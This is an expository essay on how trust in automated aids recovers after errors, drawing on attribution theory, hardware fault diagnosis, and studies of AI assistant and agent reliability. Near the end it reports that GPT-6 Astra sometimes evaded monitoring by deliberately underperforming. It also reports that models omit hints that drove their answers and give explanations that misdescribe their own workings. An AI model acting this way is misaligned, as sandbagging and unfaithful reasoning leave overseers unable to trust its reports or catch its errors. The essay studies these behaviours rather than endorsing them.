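Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues (2024), in *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, found a case where trust did not return. People looked briefly at pictures made of blue and orange squares and decided which colour was more common. The task was hard because the split was only 51 to 49. An automated aid gave its recommendation first. For 53 participants, the aid's accuracy rose from 50% to 100% over 300 trials, in steps of ten percentage points. For another 45, it fell from 100% to 50%.

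Trust in the declining aid started high and fell after a delay. Trust in the improving aid also fell, and it did not rise even during the last 50 trials, when every recommendation was correct. People using the improving aid still gave more accurate answers as it got better, so they were probably following its advice at least some of the time while reporting that they trusted it less.

This result differs from the motorway study's partly because Ebinger's drivers had seen the car drive well before their two short frights. The people with the improving aid had no such experience, because its advice was at first right only half the time, which is no better than a coin toss on a two-way choice. Their initial trust was only an expectation, and the first 50 trials gave them good reason to lower it. They later distrusted the aid because they had never built trust in it, which may be harder to overcome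 than a brief loss of trust.

First impressions seem to matter. Rittenberg and colleagues ran a second experiment in which 49 new participants used an aid that began at 70% accuracy, rose to 100% and stayed there. This time trust increased with the aid's accuracy and then levelled off. Lee and See report a similar result from earlier research, in which low initial reliability led to lower trust and reliance even after the automation improved. But a low first rating cannot be the whole explanation, because the group that started at 70% trusted its aid less during the first block of trials than the group that started at 50% did. Whether the aid was good enough to be useful early on may have mattered more. According to Yang and colleagues, an earlier review put the minimum useful level at about 70%.

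Drivers can also see whether a car is staying in its lane, but Rittenberg's participants received no feedback on their own answers or the aid's. They could judge the aid only by how often it agreed with them, so their own skill affected how well they could judge it. Suppose a person and an aid make their mistakes independently, and the aid improves from 50% to 100% correct. If the person is right 90% of the time, agreement rises from 50% to 90%. If she is right only 60% of the time, it rises from 50% to 60%. She could easily miss that change, and the aid would still seem wrong 40% of the time even though it had become perfect.

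Some evidence fits this account. Trust followed the aid's accuracy more closely when people were more confident in their own ability, although confidence is not the same as skill. *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Robot Reliability Changes* (2024), a virtual reality study, also found that people's observations of changes in a robot's reliability differed from what the underlying probabilities would predict. Yet the participants who started at 70% received no feedback either, and their trust rose, so people can sometimes notice an improvement without feedback. Where trust did not rise, the poor start and the lack of feedback probably acted together, because someone who has decided that an aid is guessing has little reason to keep comparing its answers with her own.

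Before each block, the researchers told participants that they were moving to a new location, and participants knew that soil or environmental conditions could affect the aid's accuracy from place to place. This gave them a reason to start afresh each time. But the researchers did not say whether the new location was better or worse, and knowing about the move was not enough on its own to restore trust.

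### Early errors and late errors

Researchers have disagreed for years about whether an error damages trust more at the beginning or the end of a session. Ebinger and colleagues cite two earlier studies with opposite results. One used a questionnaire after the session and found that late errors were worse. The other added up the changes in trust that people reported during the session and found that early errors were worse.

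The time of measurement could produce both results even if early and late errors have the same effect. Suppose someone uses an aid ten times and starts with a trust of 6 out of 7. An error lowers her trust to 4, and each correct answer after that raises it by half a point until it is back at 6.

| | Error on the 2nd use | Error on the 10th use |
|---|---|---|
| Drop when the error occurs | 2.0 | 2.0 |
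| Average trust over the session | 5.5 | 5.8 |
| Trust at the end | 6.0 | 4.0 |

A researcher who measures trust only at the end of a session will conclude that late errors are worse, because people have had no time to recover from them. Averaging all the ratings makes early errors look worse, because the average includes all the low ratings given during recovery from an early error, while the session ends before people finish recovering from a late one.

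Ebinger and colleagues avoided both problems by comparing each driver's trust just before and just after the first failure. Trust fell by 31% after an early failure and by 35% after a late one, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = .63). However, each group had only 20 drivers, so a moderate difference cannot be ruled out. The results are compatible with late failures reducing trust by anywhere from about 19 percentage points more than early ones to about 12 points less.

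*How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025) seems at first to support the view that late errors are worse. The researchers asked 364 people to imagine being military operators or social media moderators and showed them 14 images that an AI had classified. The AI either made no mistakes or raised one false alarm, which came on the first image, the last image or one in between. Participants rated their trust once, from 1 to 5, after the last image.

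Trust was lowest, at 2.72, when a serious error came last. But people in that condition gave their rating immediately after the error, so it is unclear whether the timing had a lasting effect or trust had not yet had time to recover. Averaged over serious and minor errors, trust was only slightly higher when the error came on the first image (3.11) than when it came on the last (3.01).

Severity made more difference at the end of the session. A minor error on the last image left trust at 3.35, well above trust after a serious one. Only the military scenario showed clear differences between individual conditions. One participant wrote that the AI had made only one mistake, "but it was a really big one." This reaction may be reasonable, because even if two aids are wrong equally often, a user should be more reluctant to follow the one whose mistakes could kill someone. Freel and colleagues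 cite earlier robot studies that disagreed about timing. In one, failures at the end of a task damaged trust most, and in another, severe errors did more harm at the beginning.

The measured effect of an explanation also depends on when researchers ask about trust. In the ten-use example, suppose a message restored trust immediately after an early error. Researchers would find a two-point benefit if they asked straight away, but none if they asked four answers later, because by then trust would have returned without the message.

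## How the cause of an error should change what a user expects next

A user who knows what caused an error can immediately form an expectation about whether it will happen again, rather than having to work out from later results whether the fault has gone. Psychologists studied how people use causes to form expectations long before anyone applied the idea to automation, mostly by asking students to explain exam results and customers to explain faulty products.

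### Locus, stability and controllability

Weiner (1985) argued in *An Attributional Theory of Achievement Motivation and Emotion* that people sort the causes of success and failure by locus, stability and controllability. Locus is whether the cause is inside or outside the person, and stability is whether it lasts, so these two correspond to the locus and duration of a machine's fault. Someone who rows across a lake may put the success down to the lake being narrow, which will still be true tomorrow, or to a helpful wind, which may be gone by then. Controllability is whether someone can change the cause at will. Tiredness and lack of effort are both internal and temporary, but a person can decide to try harder and usually cannot decide to stop being tired.

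The early version of the theory had only two dimensions, locus and stability, with one typical cause for each combination: ability (internal and stable), effort (internal and unstable), task difficulty (external and stable) and luck (external and unstable). Weiner later conceded that these were poor examples. People can improve an ability by learning, some people are lazy all their lives, and some think of themselves as lucky by nature. The name of a cause therefore does not determine how long people think it will last. Likewise, if an aid reported a "software error", one user might expect a restart to clear it, while another might take it for a defect in every copy of the program.

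Weiner also wanted to know whether ordinary people, and not just theorists, use these properties. Researchers had asked people to rate or sort causes, then looked for the properties that best explained their answers. Nearly all of the seven studies Weiner tabulated found locus, and most found stability and some form of control or intention.

Controllability is the hardest of the three to apply to an aid because a program has no will. The nearest equivalent is whether its maker or operator could have prevented the failure. *Attributional Thoughts about Consumer Behavior* (Weiner, 2000) links controllability to judgments of responsibility and to retaliation, and stability to how satisfied people expect to be with a product in future. A user may be furious with a company for a preventable fault and still be right to follow its program if the fault is gone.

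### Why stability governs the expectation of a repeat

The argument that a cause's stability matters began with a puzzle about how success and failure change people's expectations. In tasks that need skill, people usually expect to do better after a success and worse after a failure. In games of chance they often expect the opposite. For example, a gambler who has just lost thinks a win is due. The psychologist Julian Rotter and his colleagues explained the difference by locus, which is where people think an outcome came from. In their view, success raises expectations and failure lowers them when people think they caused the outcome themselves.

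Weiner objected that skill is internal and fairly stable, while luck is external and unstable, so comparing them cannot show which difference matters. In 1976, Weiner, Nierenberg and Goldstein separated stability from internality in a study of college students who were copying patterns with blocks. After a success, the students' expectations rose more if they thought the cause was stable, and it made no difference whether they thought the cause was internal.

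Weiner generalised this into an expectancy principle, in which the perceived stability of an outcome's cause influences how much people change their expectation of success. People who think the cause is stable become more certain that the outcome will happen again, while those who think it is unstable may keep the same expectation or expect a different outcome.

Weiner listed twelve supporting studies, half of which measured what people thought the cause was, while the rest supplied one. People who attributed a failure to a stable cause had lower expectations of success afterwards. Weiner admitted that none of the studies was definitive, because they often left room for other interpretations, but he found their consistency compelling. His later review, *The Contributions of an Attribution Approach to Emotion and Motivation*, describes the links between causes and expectations as definitively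 replicable. Weiner was assessing his own theory, however, and many of the original studies used students and hypothetical stories. Still, it would be surprising if people ignored how long a cause would last.

Parole decisions depend partly on whether the cause of the crime seems lasting, such as a psychopathic personality, or temporary, such as a spell of unemployment. Criminals thought the causes of their crimes were less stable than prison officials did, and they were less likely than the officials to expect that they would reoffend. A company explaining a failure of its own product may be similarly biased towards calling the cause temporary.

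Wilson and Linville (1982) argued in *Improving the academic performance of college freshmen* that people often worry more about whether a problem will last than about whether its cause lies in themselves. A student who blames bad marks on something about herself may be less discouraged if she thinks the cause is temporary.

*Predicting Trust Dynamics with Dynamic SEM in Human-AI Cooperation* (2024) reports a study by Luo which found that changes in a self-driving car's performance affected trust more when the reason was internal, such as a failed sensor, than when it was external, such as roadworks or heavy traffic. This seems to give locus a larger role, but these causes, like skill and luck, also differ in stability. A driver would expect a traffic jam to clear and might expect a failed sensor to stay failed. A traffic jam is also no evidence that the car drives badly. To show that locus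 matters in itself, an experiment would have to compare internal and external causes that last equally long and affect the car's driving equally.

### Faulty products and bad service

Like users of an automated aid, customers must decide after a failure whether to try a product again. In *Consumer Reactions to Product Failure* (Folkes, 1984), people who blamed a failure on something stable, such as a bad company, expected to be dissatisfied again, so they wanted their money back. Those who blamed something unstable, such as one bad shipment, expected the next item to be fine, so they preferred an exchange.

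Van Vaerenbergh, Orsingher and colleagues combined many studies of this kind in *A Meta-Analysis of Relationships Linking Service Failure Attributions to Customer Outcomes* (2014). Customers had stronger negative emotions when they thought the firm could have prevented the failure than when they thought the cause was lasting. Believing the failure was preventable directly affected only satisfaction with that encounter, while believing the cause was lasting also directly affected satisfaction with the firm overall. This fits Weiner's proposal that anger depends on whether the cause was controllable and longer-term judgment depends on whether it is stable. Both beliefs also affected loyalty indirectly, so a firm that fixes a lasting problem may still lose customers who are angry that it occurred.

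Customers also seem to expect a machine's failures to last longer than a person's, as the theory of the perfect automation schema would predict. An earlier study of air passengers found that they saw mechanical problems as a more permanent cause of delays than mistakes by airline staff. For *Robots or frontline employees?*, 331 people in the United States read about being served at a hotel by either a human employee or a humanoid robot. The service either succeeded or failed, and readers then rated from 1 to 7 how likely the same thing was to happen again at that hotel:

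| | Robot | Human employee |
|---|---|---|
| After a success | 6.38 | 6.38 |
| After a failure | 6.21 | 5.68 |

The ratings were identical after a success. After a failure, they were about half a point higher for the robot, or a little under half a standard deviation. This fits the theory, at least in imagined encounters with a new kind of machine.

The difference is modest, though, and people thought a repeat was likely in every condition. The questions also measured whether readers expected the same service again, which would follow from a stable cause, but not what they thought the cause was. Someone might expect the robot to fail again because its program is bad, or because the robot will still be at the desk next week, when the employee may be off duty. We can't tell from either reason whether readers would have changed their minds if they had known what went wrong.

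### From expectations to trust

In *The Role of Causal Attribution Dimensions in Trust Repair*, the management researchers Tomlinson and Mayer (2009) proposed that Weiner's properties of locus, controllability and stability together explain when a bad outcome damages someone's apparent trustworthiness and how that person can restore it. On this view, a supplier who delivers late because of a flood has less trust to repair than one who delivers late because of poor planning, and the second supplier can recover some trust by showing that the planning has changed. They also gave a role to the emotions of the person let down.

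Tomlinson, Nelson and Langlinais (2021), in *A cognitive process model of trust repair*, tested part of this account in two experiments. They predicted that a good attempt at repair would persuade the victim that the cause was unlikely to recur, and that the victim would then see the offender as fairer and, as a result, trust them more. The results supported this sequence for extensive apologies, compensation and structural changes.

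It is unclear how much of this applies to automation. An inspection program has no intentions to judge, so a user can believe that a cause will not recur without thinking about fairness. Fairness may still matter when the user judges the company that made the program. Structural change applies more easily, because its equivalent is a repair or an update, and either gives the user a reason to think that a previously stable cause is gone.

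In *Trust Dynamics*, Falcone and Castelfranchi (2004) argued more generally that a person has to interpret an outcome, by deciding what caused it, before their trust changes. They rejected the idea that success always increases trust and failure always decreases it. The trust transfer function from the pasteurisation experiments includes the size of a fault but not its cause, so two faults of the same size reduce trust by the same amount even if the operator knows that one will never recur.

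Their earlier paper, *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability* (Castelfranchi and Falcone, 2000), shows what an interpretation might contain. They calculate a degree of trust by multiplying how strongly a person believes three things: that conditions allow the task to succeed, that the other party is able to do it, and that the other party will actually do it. The third has no obvious meaning for a simple program, but the first two can explain why two letter-sorting programs each succeed 60% of the time. One can read the address on any dry letter, but 40% of its letters arrive soaked. The other receives only dry letters but can read just 60% of the addresses. Multiplying gives the same degree of trust for both, but the first program needs its letters kept dry and the second needs better software. Castelfranchi and Falcone add that a person might rely on one and not the other, even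 at equal risk.

They conclude that a single probability is too simple a description of trust. That criticism is fair if the probability isn't based on any beliefs about what causes errors. But a user can calculate the probability from such beliefs, and it will then change when those beliefs change.

### A worked example

Suppose a program in a sorting office reads handwritten postcodes, and a clerk either accepts each reading or types in the code herself. The program is normally right 95% of the time, and its errors have transient causes, such as a letter going through crooked. A stable cause, such as a bad software update, lowers the program's accuracy to 60%. The clerk is right 80% of the time on her own.

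The program then misreads a postcode, and the clerk puts the chance of a stable cause at 30%. This is reasonable if she previously put it at about 1 in 20. An error is eight times as likely with a stable fault as without one (40% against 5%), so seeing one error raises the chance of a stable fault from 1 in 20 to about 30%.

Her expectation for the next letter is an average of the two possibilities, weighted by how likely each one is:

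0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.845

This is above her own 0.80, so she should keep following the program, although with less confidence than before.

Now suppose that after each error the system displays a diagnosis, either "transient" or "stable", which is right 90% of the time for both kinds of cause. Of 1,000 clerks in this position, 700 have an error with a transient cause and 300 have one with a stable cause. Of the 700, 630 see the correct diagnosis, "transient", and 70 see "stable". Of the 300, 270 see the correct diagnosis, "stable", and 30 see "transient".

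So 660 clerks see "transient", and only 30 of them, or 4.5%, have a program with a stable fault. Another 340 see "stable", and 270 of them, or 79%, really do have one. The clerk's expectations should therefore be:

| | Chance of a stable cause | Expected accuracy of the program | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the error | 5% | 0.93 | Follow the program |
| After the error, no diagnosis | 30% | 0.845 | Follow the program |
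| After "transient" | 4.5% | 0.93 | Follow the program |
| After "stable" | 79% | 0.67 | Type in the code |

The table quantifies the claim that failure need not lower trust. After an error and a believable diagnosis of "transient", the clerk should trust the program about as much as she did before the error. The error multiplied the odds of a stable fault relative to a transient one by eight, and the diagnosis divided them by nine, so the two roughly cancel out.

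The diagnosis changes what the clerk does only when it is "stable", because without a diagnosis she would have followed the program anyway. Among the 1,000 clerks, the 660 who see "transient" follow the program and get about 616 of the next letters right. The 340 who see "stable" work alone and get 272 right. Together they get about 889 right, compared with 845 if everyone had followed the program without a diagnosis. A perfect diagnosis would raise the expected total only a little further, to 905.

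The gain is what remains after subtracting the harm done by false alarms. The 270 clerks who correctly stop following a faulty program get 54 more letters right between them, while the 70 who stop because of a false alarm get about 10 fewer right, since their program was sound. A less accurate diagnosis would produce more false alarms and a smaller benefit. If its accuracy were below about 64%, a clerk told that the error was "stable" would still expect more than 0.80 from the program, so she should ignore the diagnosis and keep following the program.

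Which diagnosis is useful depends on the user's own accuracy. A clerk who is right 90% of the time should stop following the program after an unexplained error, because its expected accuracy is then 0.845, below her 0.90. Only a diagnosis of "transient" would change that choice, because she could then go back to the program. If her accuracy were above 0.934 or below 0.672, neither diagnosis would change what she should do, though both would still change how accurate she should expect the program to be.

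Seeing "transient" also saves the clerk time. That diagnosis is nine times as likely with a transient cause as with a stable one (90% against 10%), while one correct reading is only about 1.6 times as likely (95% against 60%). These ratios multiply, so four correct readings give a ratio of 6.3 and five give about 10. The diagnosis is therefore about as strong evidence as five correct readings in a row, assuming the clerk can check each one. Seeing "stable" is only slightly stronger evidence than one further error, but she learns of the fault without first suffering that error, which may matter a great deal if the aid is steering a car.

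If the system always displays "transient", the label gives the clerk no information, because she sees the same word whatever the cause. Her expectation should therefore stay at 0.845, even though the label would be correct for the 70% of causes in this example that are transient.

If she doesn't realise this and treats the word as a real diagnosis, she will expect 0.93. The mistake gets worse with each error, because she should multiply the odds of a stable fault by eight after every misreading, but then divides them by nine when she reads the message. After five misreadings, each labelled "transient", she would think the chance of a stable fault was about 3%, lower than before the first one. Most people would stop believing the messages long before that, but a clerk who kept updating this way without questioning the diagnosis would never stop following the program.

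### Intermittent faults, narrow faults and other users

The example assumes that a stable fault affects each letter independently and at a constant rate, but an intermittent fault may come and go in spells. Suppose a loose connection leaves the program working normally in half of these spells and cuts its accuracy to 25% in the other half, which still averages 60%. If the five readings after the error all fall within one new spell and are all correct, the chance of this fault drops from 30% to only about 18%, compared with 4% in the simple model. A diagnostic test run during a good spell may also find nothing wrong.

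The example also leaves out the fault's scope. Suppose the faulty program reads ink as well as usual but cannot read pencil, and 37% of the addresses are in pencil, so it gets 60% right overall. A clerk who sees only "stable" does best by typing every code herself, which gets 80% right. If she knows about the pencil, she can follow the program for ink and type the codes for pencil, as the inspector could with glare, and get nearly 90% right. For a narrow fault, then, naming the conditions can add more than twice as much accuracy as the diagnosis of "stable" added to the average in the worked example.

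Users may not consider a cause's scope unless someone points it out. Other psychologists had proposed that people also distinguish causes that affect many situations, such as low intelligence, from causes that affect few, such as low mathematical ability. Weiner found the distinction plausible but noted that no empirical study of how people sort causes had found it.

People also differ in how they use a stated cause. Four laboratory experiments in *Trust maintenance as a function of construal level and attributions* supported the idea that people use the causal details of an apology when they are thinking concretely. People thinking more abstractly are likely to treat every apology as a simple expression of regret, whatever cause it gives. A clerk who read diagnoses that way would expect 0.845 whether the diagnosis was "transient" or "stable", and would keep following a program that was probably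 faulty.

A user's social class may affect how lasting a cause seems. *Social Class and Responses to Product-Harm Crisis* reports four studies, with 680 people in total, on how social class affects judgments of stability and willingness to buy after a product has caused harm. It argues that middle-class settings encourage people to explain events by the character of whoever was responsible, while working-class settings encourage them to look to circumstances. Two users could therefore start with different estimates of how likely a fault is to be stable, read the same message, and end with different expectations even if both reasoned correctly.

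Starting estimates matter most for users with strong all-or-none beliefs. Suppose that after the first misread postcode, a clerk thinks there is a 90% chance that the fault is stable. A diagnosis of "transient" should lower this to 50%, which gives the system an expected accuracy of 0.775. That is still below her own accuracy of 0.80, so she should keep typing the codes herself. If she is certain that the fault is stable, no diagnosis that could be wrong should change her mind.

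## What a system can know about its own failure

The clerk in the sorting office benefited from a diagnosis that was right 90% of the time. A real system has to work out its diagnosis from evidence that is often little better than the clerk's own. Engineers have worked on this problem in computer hardware for decades, and their methods classify some kinds of fault well. The methods carry over only partly to models that learn their behaviour from data, such as AI assistants, because these can give a wrong answer when nothing in them has broken.

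### How machines detect and sort faults

A system can diagnose only the failures it detects. Avizienis et al., in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, distinguish signalled failures, where a checking mechanism warns the user, from unsignalled ones. The mechanism itself can miss a failure or raise a false alarm.

*Optimal Discrimination between Transient and Permanent Faults* (Pizza, Strigini and colleagues, 1998) describes several common checks for faults. A machine may run test programs on a part that is out of service. It may store an extra check bit with each piece of data, which will no longer match if the data change by accident. Or it may run the same task on several copies of a part and treat as suspect any copy whose result differs from the majority's.

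These checks show that an output was wrong, but not how long the cause will last. A permanent fault, a transient fault and bad data from another part can all produce the same symptom. The right response differs, because a part with a transient fault can stay in use once the machine has corrected the data. In published measurements, transient faults were 4 to 1,000 times as common as permanent ones, so a machine that discarded a part after every error would mostly discard good parts. On a spacecraft, this could use up the spares early. But keeping a permanently faulty part could make the whole system fail while good spares are still available.

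The simplest way for a system to tell a permanent fault from a transient one is to retry the operation. If the error comes back, the system treats the fault as permanent, and if not, as transient. Avizienis et al. accept this reasoning, but they use "intermittent" for every fault that doesn't come back, including both transient physical faults and "elusive" bugs, which appear only under conditions that are hard to reproduce. It makes sense for engineers to group these because they look alike from outside. But a successful retry doesn't justify telling a user that the problem has gone, because an elusive bug would still be there.

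### Why an intermittent fault passes a retry

A retry can make a stable fault look transient, as with the inspection camera that has a loose cable. Suppose the system detects a garbled picture and takes another. If the sensor were dead, the second picture would be garbled too. The loose cable garbles only one picture in five, so 80% of the time the second picture is fine and the system reports a transient fault, even though the cable is still loose.

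A successful retry is strong evidence against a permanent fault but very weak evidence against an intermittent one. Suppose that 10% of garbled pictures come from a loose cable and the rest from passing interference, which spoils one picture in a hundred. One good picture after the error lowers the chance of a loose cable from 10% to about 8%, and twenty consecutive good pictures lower it to less than 0.2%. A system that waits for those twenty pictures has some justification for calling the error transient, but the inspector has no explanation in the meantime.

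These figures assume that the cable spoils pictures at random. If the bad pictures come in bursts, an immediate retry may fall in the same burst, and the system will report the fault as permanent. A technician who tests the camera the next day may find nothing wrong with it.

When a part is sent back as faulty but the workshop finds nothing wrong, maintenance engineers label it "no fault found". Khan, Phillips and colleagues (2014), in *No Fault Found Events in Maintenance Engineering Part 1*, report that most engineers who work on aircraft electronics put the rate at 30% to 50% for any given system. In their example, a fleet sends back 100 units a year at £10,000 each. At the upper rate, it would spend £500,000 a year on units in which the workshop finds nothing. Some of those units are sound, and in other cases the technicians lack the time, training or a suitable test to find the fault.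 But Khan and colleagues think that loose connections probably account for most of the published cases in electronics. A clean test result is therefore a poor reason to tell a user that a fault has cleared.

Counting errors over time works better than a single retry. *Online Diagnosis and Recovery*, by Serafini, Bondavalli and Suri, describes counters that go up when a component fails and down when it works. The system isolates a component when its count passes a threshold. Earlier systems often treated all faults as permanent or all as transient, and neither policy gave the best reliability.

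Suppose the camera's counter adds 1 for each garbled picture, subtracts 0.1 for each good one without going below zero, and raises an alarm at 3. With the loose cable, the count rises by 0.12 per picture on average and reaches 3 after about 25 pictures. With passing interference, it nearly always falls back to zero. But the count drifts upwards only if more than one picture in eleven is bad, so it could take a long time to detect a cable that spoils one in twenty. Subtracting only 0.01 for each good picture would catch that cable sooner, but ordinary interference would eventually set off the alarm too.

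If the checks come too close together, the counter registers one brief disturbance several times and the system may isolate a sound component, but longer gaps between checks let a real fault go unnoticed for longer. With careful tuning, Serafini and colleagues almost eliminated wrongful isolation in prototypes for cars and aircraft and could still catch faults that appeared only once every ten hours on average.

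Pizza and colleagues prefer to calculate the probability of a permanent fault and update it after every result. A long run of good results lowers this probability but usually doesn't bring it to zero, because the fault may be recent or the test may be unable to detect it. Their method also separates the diagnosis from the decision about what to do. This suits a user deciding how much to trust the system, because with a threshold she would see only the verdict and not how close the call was.

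None of these methods helps much if the design is at fault. Three identical cameras would all miss the same crack in the same glare, so a majority vote would still pass the part. Avizienis et al. note that identical copies work against physical faults, which strike each copy separately, but that reproducible design faults call for copies with different designs. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WSM-Aware HRI*, point out that robots also often fail because of conditions their own sensors cannot detect, such as the weather, and propose connecting robots to outside sources of data.

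### Errors that recur and errors that vary

Most errors by an AI assistant resemble the camera's trouble with glare. If the assistant miscounts the mugs in a photograph, every chip may have worked perfectly and every check bit may match. The error comes from what the model learned, and nothing signals it.

Developers can learn about the cause of an error by asking the same question again. An assistant usually makes a series of partly random choices as it writes an answer, so it can be right on one run and wrong on the next. If the answer is wrong on every run, the cause is stable. Developers can then try close variants of the question to see how broad the cause is, because a narrow one will produce a wrong answer to one version but not to the others.

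When a model answers the same question correctly on some runs and wrongly on others, the cause is usually intermittent, though it may look transient. The model does not change between runs, so if it gets a question wrong one time in six, it will keep doing so until the developer updates the model or the user changes the question. A right answer after the user presses "try again" does not show that the cause is gone, because even four runs in a row would all be right 48% of the time.

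*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) used both repetition and variants to test 18 models on 544 easy questions, more than half of which came with a picture. The questions formed 136 families, each with an original and three close variants, and each model answered every question six times. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. They averaged 86% on a stricter measure, the chance of getting all four questions in a family right on four runs each, or sixteen right answers in all.

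If a model that is right 97% of the time made its mistakes at random, it would give sixteen right answers in a row only about 61% of the time. The actual figure is much higher because the mistakes cluster on particular questions. Averaged across all 18 models, roughly half the shortfall came from questions that a model failed on every run and half from questions whose results varied, though the balance differs between models. The last column below, calculated from the published scores, estimates how often a model that gets a question wrong once would also fail the next three tries.

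| | Right on a single try | Right at least once in four tries | Right on all four tries | Three more tries all fail after an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | about 95% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | about 70% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | about 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | about 50% |

GPT-6.2 Astra had the best scores, and almost all of its few errors were stable, so telling users to try again would not help with those. With Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a much weaker model, trying again after an error would produce a right answer about half the time, but the user would have to recognise it.

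Many of the failures were also limited to one question in a family. Among the top 12 models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure fit this pattern, with the model getting the other three questions right on all six runs. Changing the question would therefore often have helped where repeating it did not. However, the variants differed in more than wording. Some changed the objects or layout of a picture, and some had a different right answer.

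Different models often failed on the same question. In one family of four spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same one, giving 78 wrong answers in 108 runs. The other three questions together produced 11 wrong answers. Asking a second assistant to check the first would have been little help on that question, because the second would probably have failed it too.

Giving a model more time to reason reduced some kinds of error much more than others. Gemini 4 Carbon's score on the strict measure rose from 55% at low reasoning effort to 98% at high effort for mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 67% to 70% for vision questions. Errors in reading pictures made up 73% of all wrong answers. A user who knew which kind of error had occurred would know whether it was worth asking the model to reason for longer.

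Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one earlier model had already got wrong, so their failure rates are a poor guide to everyday use. They also had an answer key. Without one, a working assistant can learn less from sampling its own answers. If four answers disagree, at least one is wrong and the assistant can warn the user, but if all four give the same wrong answer, the agreement looks like reliability. Repeated sampling therefore works best for catching weaker models' errors and misses most of those that remain in a model like GPT-6.2 Astra.

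### Agents that act

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task by taking actions, such as searching the web or changing a booking. Its errors can build on one another over many steps. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, none as recent as GPT-6.2 Astra. Each agent made five attempts at each of 165 general research tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 customer-service tasks from the τ-bench benchmark.

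Rabanser and colleagues scored an agent's consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs. An agent that succeeds on all five runs scores 1, and so does one that fails on all five. An agent that succeeds on four of the five scores 0.36, and one that succeeds on three scores 0.04. The measure thus separates stable failures from variable ones, whatever the agent's accuracy. Consistency was low for all the models and improved little over two years, although accuracy rose a good deal. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways of tackling a task.

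The results varied even though the researchers had turned off deliberate randomness wherever the models allowed it. Tiny differences in how busy servers carry out and round their calculations can change an answer. Other sources of variation lie outside the model. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) separates randomness from ambiguous instructions and from changes in the agent's plan. This distinction is useful to a user because retrying won't fix an ambiguous instruction, but she can clarify it herself.

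Rabanser and colleagues also made some of the agents' tools fail on purpose, for example by having a request time out. Most agents coped well, usually by retrying or finding another way. Many coped worse when the researchers only reworded the instructions. An agent that misreads an instruction gets no error message. A timeout produces one and is often temporary, so retrying is a good response.

An agent could still be useful if it could detect when it had probably failed. The researchers asked each agent to rate its confidence after finishing a task, then judged the ratings on calibration and discrimination. Calibration is whether an agent that states 80% confidence succeeds 80% of the time. Discrimination is whether it is more confident about its successes than about its failures. An agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks and always states 80% confidence has perfect calibration, but its ratings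 don't help identify which tasks it failed, just as a system that always displays "transient" doesn't help identify the cause of an error.

Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination generally improved on the customer-service tasks but not on the research tasks, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Errors in the answer key can also distort such results. Earlier researchers had found mistakes in 24 of the 50 original customer-service tasks. Removing those tasks made the agents look better calibrated, because some of their "overconfident" answers had been correct.

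Hedging in an answer is no easier to interpret. In Kelly and colleagues' test, Anthropic's models hedged on 39% of the questions they failed, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. The test did not measure how often the models hedged when they were right, so a hedge may signal an error or only be a habit of style.

Whoever deploys an agent can gather better evidence of its failures than the agent has during a single task. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends running an agent repeatedly, with more runs where results vary or mistakes are costly, and reporting its recurring failures, their severity and how often it recovered. Such a record could support a claim about a stable or intermittent cause, such as "this agent fails on about one in ten refunds of this type", which a single run could not justify.

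### Whether an assistant's account of its error can be believed

A user can also ask the assistant why it went wrong. It will nearly always give a fluent answer, but that answer is newly generated, by a process that may have little to do with the one that caused the error.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced the internal computation of Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, and found a clear mismatch between how it added two numbers and how it explained the method. When it added 36 and 59, some internal pathways estimated the rough size of the sum while others worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked for its method, its reply described carrying the one, as taught in school. The sum was correct, so there was no mistake to hide. The reply seems to have described how people usually explain addition.

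In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that an expert favoured a certain answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. Otherwise, the models gave other reasons for an answer that the hint had evidently produced. Both models are now old and the hints were artificial, but an assistant misled by a bad document could likewise leave the document out of its explanation.

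Kelly and colleagues found a simpler kind of mismatch among 132 cases, most of them from small models, in which a model made a mistake while following an easy procedure on text. In 42 of those cases, the model derived the right result step by step but then gave a different final answer. Someone who read only the steps would find no reason for the error. The counts are approximate because another model labelled the cases.

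The problem persists in more capable models. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is substantially harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and that the newer model has more control over what it writes there. In tests that pushed it to evade monitoring, it sometimes escaped detection by deliberately underperforming. These findings make its written reasoning weaker evidence of what caused an answer, though they don't show that its everyday explanations are false.

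An assistant's account is easier to believe when it rests on a record that someone else can check. "The server returned a timeout at 14:02" reports an event that can be checked in the log, whereas "I miscounted because the mugs overlapped" is a guess about the model's own workings. The guess could be right, since Kelly and colleagues found that hidden or overlapping objects played a part in 16% of failures, but the assistant is no better placed to know this than an outsider looking at the picture. Photographing the same mugs spread apart would test the guess better than asking the assistant more questions.

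A system can also lose its record of why something failed. Agents on long tasks have to summarize their earlier work to make room for more, and OpenAI acknowledges that each summary can leave out details about why a fix failed. Its coding tool, Codex, now lets GPT-6 Astra keep notes that survive this process. Without such notes, an agent that saw the cause of a failure may later only be able to guess at it.

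### What agents report when they cannot finish

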